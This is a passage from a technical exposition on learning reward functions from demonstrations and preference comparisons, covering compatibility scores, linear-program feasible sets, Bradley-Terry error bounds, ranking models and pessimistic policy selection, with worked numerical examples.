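| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

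The score correctly rates the swapped reward as nearly right and the third reward as badly wrong, whereas the feasible set excludes both. But the score can't distinguish the swapped reward from the fourth, which ranks soup first. Under both, the muffin is within 0.01 of the best dish, and the diner's choices contain no other information. An agent that maximised the fourth reward would order the soup. The zero reward gets a perfect score, as it would for any diner. Lazzati and colleagues attribute these failures to the demonstrations, and they are right that no score based only on the muffin-eater's policy could show that soup is bad.

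The score also depends on the reward's scale. Multiplying the third reward by 0.005 doesn't change its ranking of the dishes, but its score falls from 2 to 0.01. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that analysts should compare scores only between rewards on the same scale. They also consider the ratio of J(π_E, r) to J*(r). Rescaling the reward doesn't change this ratio, but adding a constant does. They show that every graded score based only on J(π_E, r) and J*(r) changes under at least one of these operations.

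We can avoid this by using a third value, for instance by dividing C(r) by the gap between J*(r) and the value of a policy that picks actions at random. The third reward then scores 1.5 at any scale, and the swapped reward scores about 0.015. The zero reward has no score because C(r) and the gap are both zero. The reward that puts soup first and cake last still scores about 0.015, so the ambiguity about soup remains.

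### How CATY-IRL computes the score

CATY-IRL, the algorithm that Lazzati and colleagues propose, estimates the two parts of the score from separate data:

1. Explore the environment with the reward-free routine and store the transitions. This step uses neither the demonstrations nor the candidate rewards.
2. Average the demonstrator's feature vectors at each step. For a candidate reward with parameters θ_h, multiply each average by θ_h and add up the results to estimate J(π_E, r).
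3. Plan for the candidate reward with the stored transitions to estimate J*(r).
4. Subtract the first estimate from the second and accept the reward if the difference is at most Δ.

Only steps 2 to 4 need repeating for a new candidate, and they require no new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated score is within ε of the true score for every linear reward at once. In a linear MDP this takes on the order of

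H³d log(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations and H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes of exploration.

The required numbers of demonstrations and episodes don't depend on the number of states. With H = 10, d = 50 and ε = 1, they are 50,000 demonstrations and 2.5 × 10⁸ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Scores range from 0 to 20 in this case, so an error of 1 is tolerable but not small. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 100 times as many demonstrations and episodes.

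The analyst can choose Δ to suit the purpose. With Δ = ε, the algorithm accepts every feasible reward, and every reward it accepts has a true score of at most 2ε. With Δ = 0, it accepts fewer bad rewards, but sampling error may also make it reject the true one.

The demonstration bound appears to be loose by a factor of H. The average of n feature vectors of length at most 1 is typically within 1/√n of its expected value. Multiplying by a θ_h of length at most √d and summing over H steps gives an error of about H√(d/n). Setting this equal to ε gives H²d/ε² demonstrations, or 5,000 in the example. Much of that number comes from requiring the estimate to be accurate for all rewards at once. For a single reward that the designer wrote down before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 740 demonstrations are enough to estimate J(π_E, r) to within 1 with 95% confidence, whatever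 d is.

For exploration, the true requirement may be much larger than the formula suggests. When Lazzati and colleagues prove their result for a known policy, their bound has a second term of order H⁶d^(9/2)/ε, which they leave out of the theorem. In the example this term is about 4.4 × 10¹³, and it exceeds the main term until ε falls below about 6 × 10⁻⁶. CATY-IRL uses the same exploration routine, so the same term probably applies. A simulator that runs 100,000 steps per second would finish 2.5 × 10⁸ episodes in about seven hours, but 4.4 × 10¹³ would take 140 years. (This is an upper bound, and the routine may need far fewer episodes in practice.)

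The minimum number of episodes needed is unknown. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder* proves that even an agent that sees its reward while exploring needs on the order of d²H²/ε² episodes to find a good policy, which is 250,000 here. Lazzati and colleagues conjecture that the d² is unavoidable for their problem too, but they have no lower bound for linear MDPs. They prove that CATY-IRL's exploration is optimal up to logarithmic factors for tabular MDPs.

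### Demonstrators who make mistakes, and logged data

The results so far assume an optimal demonstrator. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) allows one whose suboptimality lies between two known numbers, L and U. A reward is then feasible if its score is between L and U, and CATY-IRL needs the same order of data as with an optimal demonstrator.

If the demonstrator is modeled as soft-optimal, an analyst could set the upper limit U by estimating how random the demonstrator's choices are. Because of the entropy bonus, a soft-optimal policy can fall short of the highest expected reward, but by no more than its own entropy. For example, if a demonstrator with a noise constant of 1 makes one choice between two actions and picks the better one with probability 0.8, the entropy is 0.50 and the actual shortfall is 0.28.

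The lower limit L can be even more useful. Suppose another diner eats the soup, and we know the diner loses at least 1 by doing so. The loss is 2 under the true reward and the swapped reward, so both pass. It is zero under the two rewards that put soup first and under the zero reward, so this one known mistake rules out all three, which no number of muffin choices could do.

All of this assumes that someone can explore the environment. If the analyst has only a fixed dataset, J*(r) may be impossible to estimate, because an unrecorded action might lead to states where the candidate reward r is high. For this case, *Reward Compatibility* defines more cautious versions of the score and gives an algorithm for tabular MDPs, CATY-OFF-IRL. The dataset must contain on the order of H⁴S/(ε²d_min) trajectories, again ignoring logarithmic factors, where d_min reflects how well the data cover the rarest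 recorded state-action pairs. With 1,000 states, five actions, equal coverage of all 5,000 pairs, H = 10 and ε = 1, this is 5 × 10¹⁰ trajectories.

The offline result doesn't extend to linear MDPs, which Lazzati and colleagues leave to future work. Their measure of coverage counts individual state-action pairs, but linear MDPs need one based on feature directions.

### Feasible rewards as a linear program

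A different method builds the feasible set from logged demonstrations without any exploration. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, work with tabular MDPs that have an infinite horizon and a discount factor γ. They use the fact that the Bellman equation can be written as a set of inequalities. Let v be any function of the state such that

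v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ E[v(s') | s,a]

for every state and action. Then v is at least as large as the optimal value in every state. If the average of some such v over starting states equals the demonstrator's value, no policy can do better, and the demonstrator is optimal.

The demonstrator's value is also linear in r, since it is the sum of each state-action pair's reward times the demonstrator's discounted visit frequency for that pair. All the conditions are therefore linear in r and v together, so the feasible rewards form a polyhedron, which standard software can search for a reward with some further property. With real data, Kim and colleagues estimate the frequencies from the demonstrations, relax the constraints to allow for sampling error, and let the demonstrator fall short of the optimum by a chosen amount.

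The theorem says that under any reward in the estimated set, the demonstrator does nearly as well as every policy that visits no state-action pair more than B times as often as the demonstrator. With total reward scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the main error term is about B√(2SA log(2/δ)/N) for N trajectories, S states and A actions. With ten states, two actions and B = 2, reducing this term to 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 77,000 trajectories. Another term, (1 + B)γ^H, arises because recordings stop after H steps, and more trajectories do not reduce it. At γ = 0.95, it exceeds 1 when H = 20 and is about 0.02 when H = 100.

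Kim and colleagues also state that a large enough B extends the guarantee to every policy, but this fails for policies that take actions the demonstrator never takes. Their method multiplies each inequality by how often the data contain that state-action pair, so the inequalities for unseen pairs reduce to 0 ≥ 0, and the method sets the rewards of those pairs to zero. If a diner has only eaten muffins, a reward of −1 for muffins can satisfy the remaining constraints, even though every other dish, with a reward of zero, would then be better. The guarantee therefore covers only policies that stay within the recorded pairs. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in each state, there is no other such policy to compare with, and the guarantee holds trivially.

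The estimated set also always contains the zero reward. To avoid choosing it, Kim and colleagues pick the reward that maximises the demonstrator's advantage over a poor policy, such as one that acts at random. This requires a few trajectories from the poor policy.

Linear programming also makes it easy to add logged preferences. Each label becomes a constraint that the preferred trajectory's return be at least the other's, minus an allowance for error. This doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model. The allowance is necessary because people sometimes contradict themselves, and without it, two opposite labels for the same pair would force the two returns to be equal.

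Kim and colleagues conclude that a reward in the set violates the constraint from a new labeled pair with probability at most √(log(1/δ)/(2n)). With n = 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, this is about 4%. The bound holds for a reward fixed before seeing the labels. A reward fitted to those labels needs a further term that grows with the number of parameters, because a flexible enough reward can satisfy 1,000 constraints by chance.

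In simulations with ten states and two actions, the linear program generally recovered the optimal behaviour more accurately than maximum likelihood did from the same number of demonstrations, and adding comparisons improved its accuracy further. It also did better than maximum likelihood from comparisons alone. In that test, however, the simulated labeller always preferred the trajectory with the higher true return. Such labels contradict the Bradley-Terry model and satisfy the linear program's constraints exactly, so the result is little evidence of how the methods compare with noisy labellers.

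If the analyst makes the reward and v linear in a few parameters, the problem remains a linear program and is faster to solve. The theorem's error term still contains SA, though, so this parameterization doesn't provide the statistical saving expected from a linear MDP.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

One demonstrator's choices leave the reward largely undetermined, but different people make different mistakes, so combining their data can narrow the possibilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses data from several people, none of whom has to be optimal. The analyst specifies an upper limit on each demonstrator's suboptimality and keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their limit. If the specified limits are correct, the true reward is always among those kept, and adding a demonstrator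 can only remove candidates.

Suppose a second diner eats cake, and the analyst declares that both this diner and the muffin-eater lose at most 0.05. This rules out the reward with soup best and cake worst, under which the cake-eater would lose 2. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 0.98 for the cake and 1 for the soup still fits. Upper limits on these losses can show that soup is at most slightly better than the other dishes, but showing that it is worse requires a lower limit on a soup-eater's loss, or a comparison.

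Two theorems give conditions under which the truly optimal policy is nearly optimal under every surviving reward. The first applies when a mixture of the demonstrators visits state-action pairs about as often as the truly optimal policy does. Under any surviving reward, the truly optimal policy then falls short of the best policy by at most the total difference in visit frequencies plus the mixture's average declared limit. If the difference is 0.10 and the average limit is 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.15.

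The second theorem requires that any reward under which the optimal policy scores poorly also makes some demonstrator's loss exceed the declared limit. No demonstrator needs to be close to optimal, but the declared limits must be tight. If a demonstrator loses 0.1 and the analyst declares a limit of 0.5, that demonstrator's data rule out very few rewards.

Neither theorem rules out a constant reward, so Kim and colleagues select a reward by maximising the demonstrators' average advantage over a baseline policy. They can also add a penalty that stops unseen state-action pairs from looking optimal, which addresses the earlier linear program's problem with unrecorded actions.

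The test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew one shortcut and otherwise walked. Under the learned reward, the optimal policy fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. For a maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward to the pooled data, the shortfall decreased only from 0.564 to 0.550. These figures are compatibility scores for the optimal policy, so they don't measure how well an agent trained on the learned reward would perform.

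A second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and five demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. Kim and colleagues measured how often the trained model scored a fully correct response above a nearly correct one. Their method did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than the 50% expected from a constant reward, because it favours what demonstrators do often and most of these demonstrators' tool calls were wrong. The language model experiment replaced the exact constraints with penalties in a neural network's training loss, so the theorems no longer guarantee that the method keeps the true reward.

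The declared limits are the hardest input to obtain, because an analyst who doesn't know the reward seldom knows how much each person loses under it. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. If the limits become too tight, the constraints exclude the true reward.

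## Estimating the reward from logged comparisons

Comparisons let an analyst ask about bad behaviour that no competent demonstrator would show. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the labels also give information about how much better one behaviour is than another, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how much reward each person loses. Fitting a linear reward to these labels is logistic regression. It requires no planning and no model of the dynamics, so the error is simpler to analyse than with demonstrations.

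### The likelihood

Suppose record i compares two trajectories, and let x_i be the summed features of the first minus the summed features of the second. If the reward uses the same θ at every step, the difference in return is θ·x_i. Write y_i = 1 if the label favours the first trajectory and y_i = 0 otherwise, and let σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) be the logistic function. The Bradley-Terry model gives y_i = 1 the probability σ(θ·x_i), so the average negative log-likelihood is

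ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) Σ [y_i log σ(θ·x_i) + (1 − y_i) log(1 − σ(θ·x_i))].

The derivative of log σ(u) is 1 − σ(u), and the derivative of log(1 − σ(u)) is −σ(u). The gradient is therefore

(1/n) Σ [σ(θ·x_i) − y_i] x_i,

and differentiating again gives the curvature,

(1/n) Σ σ'(θ·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ, where σ'(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) = 1/(2 + e^u + e^−u).

Gradient descent raises the weight of a feature when trajectories with more of it win more often than the current θ predicts. The slope σ' is always positive, so the loss is convex. The slope is largest at u = 0, where it equals 1/4, and falls towards zero as the comparison becomes more one-sided. If the weights differ between steps, the same formulas hold with Hd features instead of d.

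### The error bound

Zhu and colleagues begin with comparisons of two actions in the same state. They assume that no feature vector is longer than L and that θ is no longer than B, so two rewards can differ by at most R = 2LB. The smallest slope that the model allows is then

γ = 1/(2 + e^R + e^−R).

Let Σ_D be the average of x_i x_iᵀ over the data, and let e be the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

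√(eᵀ(Σ_D + λI)e) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

If Σ_D is invertible, λ can be zero, and the bound becomes √(d/n) divided by the smallest slope, apart from C and the δ term. (The lemma as printed has LB in the exponents of γ, but its proof uses 2LB. With LB = 5, 1/γ is 150 in the printed version and 22,028 in the proof.)

The proof has three steps:

1. At the true θ, the gradient is an average of independent errors, each a predicted probability minus a label. These errors have mean zero. When the gradient's length is measured with the inverse of Σ_D, it is at most of order √(d/n), however the data are spread over the features.
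2. The slope is at least γ for every θ the analyst allows. Moving from the true θ to the estimate therefore lifts the loss above its tangent line by at least (γ/2)eᵀΣ_De.
3. The estimate minimises the loss, so the loss there is no higher than at the true θ. The tangent line must fall by at least as much as the curvature lifts the loss. The fall is at most the gradient's length times √(eᵀΣ_De), and dividing both sides by √(eᵀΣ_De) gives the bound.

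Zhu and colleagues leave C unspecified, but we can follow their proof with explicit constants. For λ = 0 the result is

√(eᵀΣ_De) ≤ (1/γ) √((d + 2√(d log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ))/n).

The first step loses precision in much the same way as the proof of Li and colleagues for demonstrations, because it allows for every label being as noisy as a coin flip. In large samples, the covariance of the estimate is the inverse of the curvature divided by n, so the typical error is at most √(d/(γn)). This formula divides by the square root of the slope γ instead of by γ, so with R = 10 it multiplies the error by 148 instead of 22,028.

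No estimator can improve on the rate √(d/n). Zhu and colleagues cite *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) for this, which gives each item its own parameter and proves upper and lower bounds that match up to constants. The idea is to find parameters that the labels can't separate. If two candidates differ by Δ, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions for one label is at most (Δ·x)²/8, so the total over n labels is at most nΔᵀΣ_DΔ/8. In d dimensions, we can choose a set of candidates whose number is exponential in d and whose distances from each other are of order √(d/n). The total divergence is then of order d, and if the constant is small enough, this is too little to identify the right candidate reliably.

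The match is only in the dependence on d and n. The constants in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* still depend on the ratio of the logistic curve's steepest slope to its slope at the largest possible difference. For R = 10, this ratio is about 5,500.

### Close calls and foregone conclusions

The constant γ is set for the worst case, in which every comparison is as lopsided as the model permits, but in a real dataset each comparison contributes according to its own slope. The table shows how many labels it takes to reduce the standard error of a single unknown weight to 10% of the weight's value, if every pair has the same return difference.

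| Return difference | Better option wins | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 40,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

The last row is rough because we expect only one dissenting label among the 22,000. Near-ties are uninformative because their labels are almost coin flips, and so are very lopsided pairs, because their labels are almost unanimous. The most informative reward difference is about 2.4.

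A large gap in return can still be measured if the log contains intermediate trajectories. Suppose two trajectories differ in return by 10, and four others divide the gap into five steps of 2. With 200 labels for each step, the standard error of the total gap is about 0.49. If all 1,000 labels instead compared the first two trajectories directly, they would usually be unanimous and, like a demonstrator's near-certain choices, would give no finite estimate without a limit on θ.

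### Features that the pairs seldom vary

Suppose the true parameter is (1, 0) and the log holds 1,000 comparisons whose items differ by 1 in the first feature only, and 10 whose items differ by 1 in the second only. In the first group, the item with more of the first feature wins 73% of the time. The slope of the logistic function there is 0.197, so the standard error of the first weight is 1/√(1000 × 0.197), or 0.07. In the second group, each item is equally likely to win and the slope is 0.25, so the standard error of the second weight is 1/√(10 × 0.25), or 0.63. Readings of the reward with unit noise would give standard errors of 0.03 and 0.32, so preference labels roughly double the error here.

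With an error of 0.63, the second feature, which the labeller doesn't care about, can get a weight nearly as large in size as that of the feature that matters. If 7 of the 10 labels favour the item with more of the second feature, that feature's estimated weight is log(7/3), or 0.85. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, happens in 34% of datasets.

The square root of eᵀΣ_De is typically about 0.095 in this example. That looks reassuring because the ten badly measured comparisons are only 1% of the data. If the analyst limits θ to length at most 1, then R = 1, and the bound with explicit constants gives 0.57 at 95% confidence. This guarantees an error below 0.58 for the first weight and below 5.8 for the second. The second guarantee is useless, since two vectors of length at most 1 can't differ by more than 2.

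Without the last ten comparisons, the bound with λ = 0 would not limit the error in the second weight. A positive λ adds a limit, but an uninformative one. Substituting the value Zhu and colleagues suggest, λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), gives an error of at most √2 × C × B for every n, which only restates the analyst's own limit on θ.

Even when two features vary in the data, their effects on reward can be impossible to separate. If the longer answer in every pair is also more polite by a proportional amount, the labels determine only a weighted sum of the length and politeness weights, not each weight separately. The reward of a policy that writes long, rude answers depends on a weighted difference between them, which the labels don't determine.

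For the same reason, comparisons usually determine the reward of one item only relative to another. In an example by Zhu and colleagues, two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them reveals the second weight but not the first, and the reward of each action depends on the first. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference vector from the features before bounding the error, and suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

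When each item has its own parameter, coverage depends on which pairs were compared. These pairs form the links of a graph, and *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) shows that the best achievable plain error depends on the graph's shape. Take 11 items with equal rewards and 1,000 comparisons. If the items form a chain and each is compared 100 times with the next, the estimated difference between the two ends has a standard error of 0.63. If instead ten of the items are each compared 100 times with the eleventh, the estimated difference between any two of the ten has a standard error of 0.28. The typical data-weighted error is 0.2 in both designs. If the graph splits into two unconnected groups, it is impossible to tell from the labels which group is better, however many labels there are.

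### Whole trajectories or single actions

A trajectory label gives one bit about the sum of H rewards, which can hide differences at individual steps. Suppose an agent chooses a or b at each of two steps, and the log contains only the trajectories a-then-b and b-then-a, so each action appears at each step half the time. The comparisons show how much larger a's advantage over b is at the first step than at the second, but not whether a is better at either step. Whether a is better by 0.5 at both steps or worse by 0.5 at both, the two trajectories have the same total reward, so each label is equally likely to favor either one. Observing the reward at each step would show which action is better there.

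In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that trajectory labels may not suffice to find a good policy, even if the data cover every action the optimal policy takes at each step. The lower bound on the learned policy's suboptimality doesn't shrink with more data. The data must cover whole trajectories or, when rewards are linear, at least the feature differences between them. Without linear rewards, covering trajectories can be much harder than covering the actions at each step. Zhan and colleagues construct problems with H steps where a policy's actions are at most C times as frequent as in the data at every step, but its trajectories are C^H times as frequent. With C = 2 and H = 10, that is 1,024 times.

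One trajectory label can inform many weights, though, when the data are well varied. Suppose each of ten steps has its own weight, all close to zero, and the two trajectories differ by +1 or −1 at each step, independently. With 1,000 trajectory labels, the standard error of each weight is about 0.06. If each label instead compares immediate rewards at a single step, 1,000 labels give 100 per weight, and the standard error is 0.2. The advantage of trajectory labels depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption that people judge the total of ten rewards as precisely as they judge one.

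When returns can differ widely, the slope favours comparisons of single actions over comparisons of trajectories. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2024) studies trajectory labels in a linear MDP with rewards between 0 and 1. Returns can then differ by up to H, and the inverse of the smallest slope is 2 + e^H + e^−H, or about 22,000 for H = 10. (The corresponding lemma of Zhu and colleagues omits the growing exponential, so its printed γ exceeds 1/3, which is impossible because the logistic curve's slope is never above 1/4.) Wu and Sun also mention a linear model for returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, in which the probability of preferring a trajectory is ½(1 + the return difference). Its slope is 1/2 everywhere, so pairs with very different returns remain informative, but it makes a different assumption about how people's preferences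 depend on returns.

Their algorithm chooses which pairs to label. It draws pairs of reward parameters from a distribution around the current estimate and requests a label only if the two parameters disagree enough, on average, about the difference in return. This concentrates labels on poorly measured directions. With a fixed log, the analyst can compute the same disagreement but can't request labels to reduce it.

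A labeller who compares two actions may judge only their immediate rewards, or may also consider where the actions lead. Zhu and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues model the second case by replacing the reward difference in the logistic function with the difference in the optimal policy's action values. This equals the difference in advantage, since an action's advantage is its value minus the value of the state. The estimator and its bound keep the same form, but θ now describes action values instead of rewards.

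Confusing the two meanings can lead to bad decisions. Suppose watching a film gives a reward of 1 tonight and 0 tomorrow, while studying gives 0 tonight and 0.6 tomorrow. A labeller who considers both days values the film 0.4 more and prefers it 60% of the time. If an analyst reads the 0.4 as tonight's reward difference and then adds tomorrow's 0.6 when planning, they will count tomorrow's reward twice and wrongly conclude that studying is better by 0.2.

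Labels give the analyst a statistical advantage if interpreted correctly. The gap between two action values can be small even over a long horizon if mistakes are easy to correct. If the largest gap is 2, the inverse of the smallest slope is 9.5 instead of 22,000. However, the labeller has to know what the optimal policy would do next. As with demonstrations, the analyst still has to subtract the expected future value to recover the reward.

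### Rankings of several items

Labellers can also rank K items at once. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller chooses the top item, with each item's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then chooses among the remaining items in the same way until all are ranked. If three items have exponentiated rewards of 3, 2 and 1, the probability of ranking them in that order is 3/6 × 2/3, or one third. With two items, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

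An analyst can maximise the likelihood of the full rankings, or split each ranking of K items into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fit them as if they were separate comparisons. InstructGPT's developers split the rankings, according to Zhu and colleagues. Splitting gives a consistent estimate because under Plackett-Luce each pair on its own follows the Bradley-Terry model. However, Zhu and colleagues prove that the full likelihood is more efficient in large samples. In their simulations with three features, it had the smaller error for both K = 4 and K = 9, with a wider gap for K = 9. The published error bound for the full likelihood still has an extra factor of K², or 81 for nine items, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to a loose analysis.

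We can calculate the difference exactly when all items have equal rewards and separate parameters.

| | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a ranking | 6 | 36 |
| Independent random comparisons worth as much as one ranking | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| Extra rankings needed if the analyst splits them into pairs | 6% | 14% |

Splitting therefore wastes little data in this case. Treating the pairs as independent when reporting uncertainty is a worse mistake, because if A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C. With nine items, ignoring this dependence makes the standard errors too small by a factor of 1.8. Longer rankings are also harder for the labeller, and Zhu and colleagues cite advice to rank no more than seven options.

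### When the data contain ratings

Some datasets contain a numerical score for each response, but developers often convert the scores into pairs. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study when this helps. They compare two least-squares methods. The pointwise method fits each score, and the pairwise method fits the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Both use the size of the gap between scores, which a preference label discards. They leave the logistic loss of the Bradley-Terry model to future work.

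In their model, a score is the sum of a part that depends on the response, a part that depends only on the prompt, and noise. The response part must fit the reward class, but the prompt part can be anything. Suppose an easy prompt has answers of three and four pages with scores of 8 and 7.5, and a hard prompt has answers of one and two pages with scores of 4 and 3.5. A pointwise fit on length, with an intercept, estimates that each extra page adds 1.5 to the score, although within each prompt an extra page lowers it by 0.5. The pairwise method finds the decrease of 0.5 because comparing answers to the same prompt cancels the prompt's effect.

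For linear rewards, Lee and colleagues bound the mean squared error of the predicted differences between responses to the same prompt. With N scores and noise variance s², the leading term of the pairwise bound is s²d_C/N, where d_C is the number of feature directions that vary within prompts. The pointwise bound has a leading noise term of s²d/N, plus an error from the prompt effect that more data may not remove. Both bounds require enough distinct prompts, and the pairwise method needs at least two responses per prompt.

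Neither method is always more accurate. If prompts have no effect of their own, taking differences discards information that the absolute scores contain. Lee and colleagues give an example with one feature that usually equals 1 and occasionally equals 2. When the reward is exactly proportional to the feature, every score helps to estimate the weight, but a difference helps only if the pair contains the rare value. If that value appears 1% of the time, the standard error from differences is about ten times as large as the standard error from absolute scores.

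Their simulations, which used 200 contexts with 8 actions each, show the same trade-off. Without a context effect, the pointwise method chose better actions than the pairwise method in every test where the data contained some of the rarer actions. When rarer actions made up 2% of the data, the pairwise method overtook the pointwise method as the context effect grew.

A second experiment used 1,000 prompts, 800 of them for training, with up to 512 scored responses per training prompt. Lee and colleagues fitted linear rewards to 3,072 features from a fixed language model, using scores from three existing reward models. With 64 or more responses per prompt, the pairwise method had significantly lower regret, meaning that the responses it selected came closer to the best available. At 512 responses, its regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower for the three reward models. Few human datasets have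 64 ratings per prompt, so the result is more relevant to automated scoring.

### One likelihood for demonstrations and comparisons

A demonstrated action resembles the first choice in a ranking of all available actions, and Zhu and colleagues write its likelihood in this way. If demonstrations and labels are independent given the reward, their likelihoods multiply. For a one-step problem, let z_i be the preferred item's features minus the rejected item's. The combined loss is

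−Σ_i log σ(β_c θ·z_i) − Σ_j [β_d θ·φ(s_j,a_j) − log Σ_b exp(β_d θ·φ(s_j,b))].

The first sum runs over comparisons and the second over demonstrations. The constants β_c and β_d measure how reliably the labeller and the demonstrator pick the better option. The loss is convex when these constants are fixed. In problems with several steps, the min-max loss from feature matching, multiplied by the number of demonstrations, can replace the second sum. The problem stays convex, but computing the min-max loss requires the dynamics.

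Curvatures also add, so each source makes the estimate more precise in the directions it has information about. In the two-feature example, suppose we add 100 demonstrations, each recording a choice between actions that differ only in the second feature, by 1. With both constants equal to 1, the standard error of the second weight falls from 0.63 to 0.19, and that of the first stays at 0.07.

Demonstrations are most useful for learning about features that competent people trade off against each other, while comparisons can also cover outcomes that competent people avoid. Comparisons also provide evidence against the zero reward, which predicts an even split for every pair and fits badly if people usually prefer the same option in a pair.

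The combined loss assumes that the labeller and the demonstrator share the same reward. Only the ratio of β_d to β_c can be estimated, and only if both sources provide information about some feature combination with a nonzero weight. Setting β_d too high gives the demonstrations too much influence. A simple check on the shared-reward assumption is to fit the two datasets separately and compare the weights that can be estimated from both. If the estimate of the second weight is 0.85 from the labels, with a standard error of 0.63, and −0.1 from the demonstrations, with a standard error of 0.2, the gap of 0.95 is only 1.4 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it. With ten times as much data from each source, the same gap would be 4.5 standard errors, and pooling the data would then average two different rewards into one that fits neither the labeller nor the demonstrator.

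## From reward error to the quality of the policy

Analysts usually estimate a reward to choose a policy. The policy with the highest estimated value is often one whose value is overestimated, so a small average error over the data does not guarantee a good choice. A guarantee for the policy also requires a bound on the error in each policy's value and a way to avoid choosing policies for which that bound is large.

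### The value error of a fixed policy

Suppose the dynamics are known and the reward uses the same θ at every step. A policy π with expected feature counts φ(π) then has the value J(π) = θ·φ(π), and its estimated value is Ĵ(π) = θ̂·φ(π). With e = θ̂ − θ, the Cauchy-Schwarz bound for a single state-action pair carries over to the whole policy:

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| = |e·φ(π)| ≤ √(eᵀΛe) × √(φ(π)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(π)).

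The bounds for the estimators control the first factor, which is the same for every policy. The second factor depends on how well the data cover the policy's expected features. If the weights differ between steps, the same argument applies after we stack the H weight vectors into one long vector and do the same with the features. Because the bound uses expected features, an overestimate in some states can offset an underestimate in others.

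We can apply this to the log with 1,000 comparisons that vary only the first feature and 10 that vary only the second. The true θ is (1, 0). Action A has features (1, 0) and action B has features (0, 2), so A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. Suppose 7 of the 10 labels on the second feature favour it, and a fit with a light penalty on the length of θ returns (1, 0.6).

| Action | True reward | Estimate | Standard error | Estimate minus one standard error |
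|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1.26 | −0.06 |

The greedy rule picks B, which has the highest estimate, and loses 1. If we weight each comparison by the slope of the logistic curve, Λ is diagonal with entries 197 and 2.5. The data-weighted error is then 0.95, and the bound for B is 0.95 × 1.26 = 1.2. This equals the actual error because all the error is in the one direction that B uses.

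### Why the chosen policy needs coverage too

Let π* be the optimal policy and π̂ the one the analyst chooses. The suboptimality splits into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

If π̂ has the highest estimated value, the middle bracket is at most zero, so the loss is at most the amount by which the estimate undervalues the optimal policy plus the amount by which it overvalues the chosen one. In the example, these amounts are 0 and 1.2 and the middle bracket is −0.2, so the total loss is 1.

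Bounding the loss therefore requires value-error bounds for both π* and π̂. The bound for π̂ is harder to obtain because π̂ depends on the errors. Suppose that 100 actions are all worth 0, with independent errors of standard deviation 1 in their estimates, and that one well-measured action is worth 2. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the 100 averages 2.5. In 90% of datasets, at least one of them exceeds 2, so greedy choice takes a worthless action. Since nobody knows beforehand which policy will have the highest estimated value, a guarantee for greedy choice generally requires data that cover every policy the analyst might choose.

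### Subtracting the uncertainty

Pessimism removes the requirement on π̂. Let Γ(π) be a bound on the value error that holds for every policy at once, and choose the policy with the largest lower bound, Ĵ(π) − Γ(π). Then

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − Γ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − Γ(π*) ≥ J(π*) − 2Γ(π*).

The first and last inequalities hold because Γ bounds the error, and the middle one because π̂ has the largest lower bound. The loss is at most 2Γ(π*), which depends only on how well the data cover the optimal policy. The argument doesn't use the optimality of π*, so it also limits how far π̂ can fall below any other policy. If the data don't cover the optimal policy but do cover a fairly good one, π̂ is still guaranteed to do nearly as well as that one.

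In the two-feature example, subtracting one standard error puts A ahead of B, but with different labels one might not be enough. The next table uses plain maximum likelihood and keeps the standard errors at the values above.

| Standard errors subtracted | Labels (of 10) for the second feature at which B wins | Share of datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 or more | 17% |
| 1 | 8 or more | 5% |
| 2 | 9 or more | 1% |

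Pessimism can lead to the worse action. If the true parameter were (1, 0.6), B would be the better action by 0.2, but an analyst who subtracts a standard error would still take A. The method gives up possible gains where data are scarce, and better planning cannot recover them without more data.

### Pessimistic value iteration

When a problem has several steps and unknown dynamics, the analyst also has to estimate where actions lead. An action can look good because the few times it was recorded, it led to good states by chance. Suppose an action leads half the time to a state worth 10 and otherwise to a state worth 0, and the log contains two records of it. In a quarter of such datasets, both records show the state worth 10, so the estimated future value is 10 instead of 5, however accurate the reward estimate is.

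Li and colleagues plan with pessimistic value iteration, which Jin, Yang and Wang analysed in 2021 for datasets that include the rewards. It works backwards from the last step:

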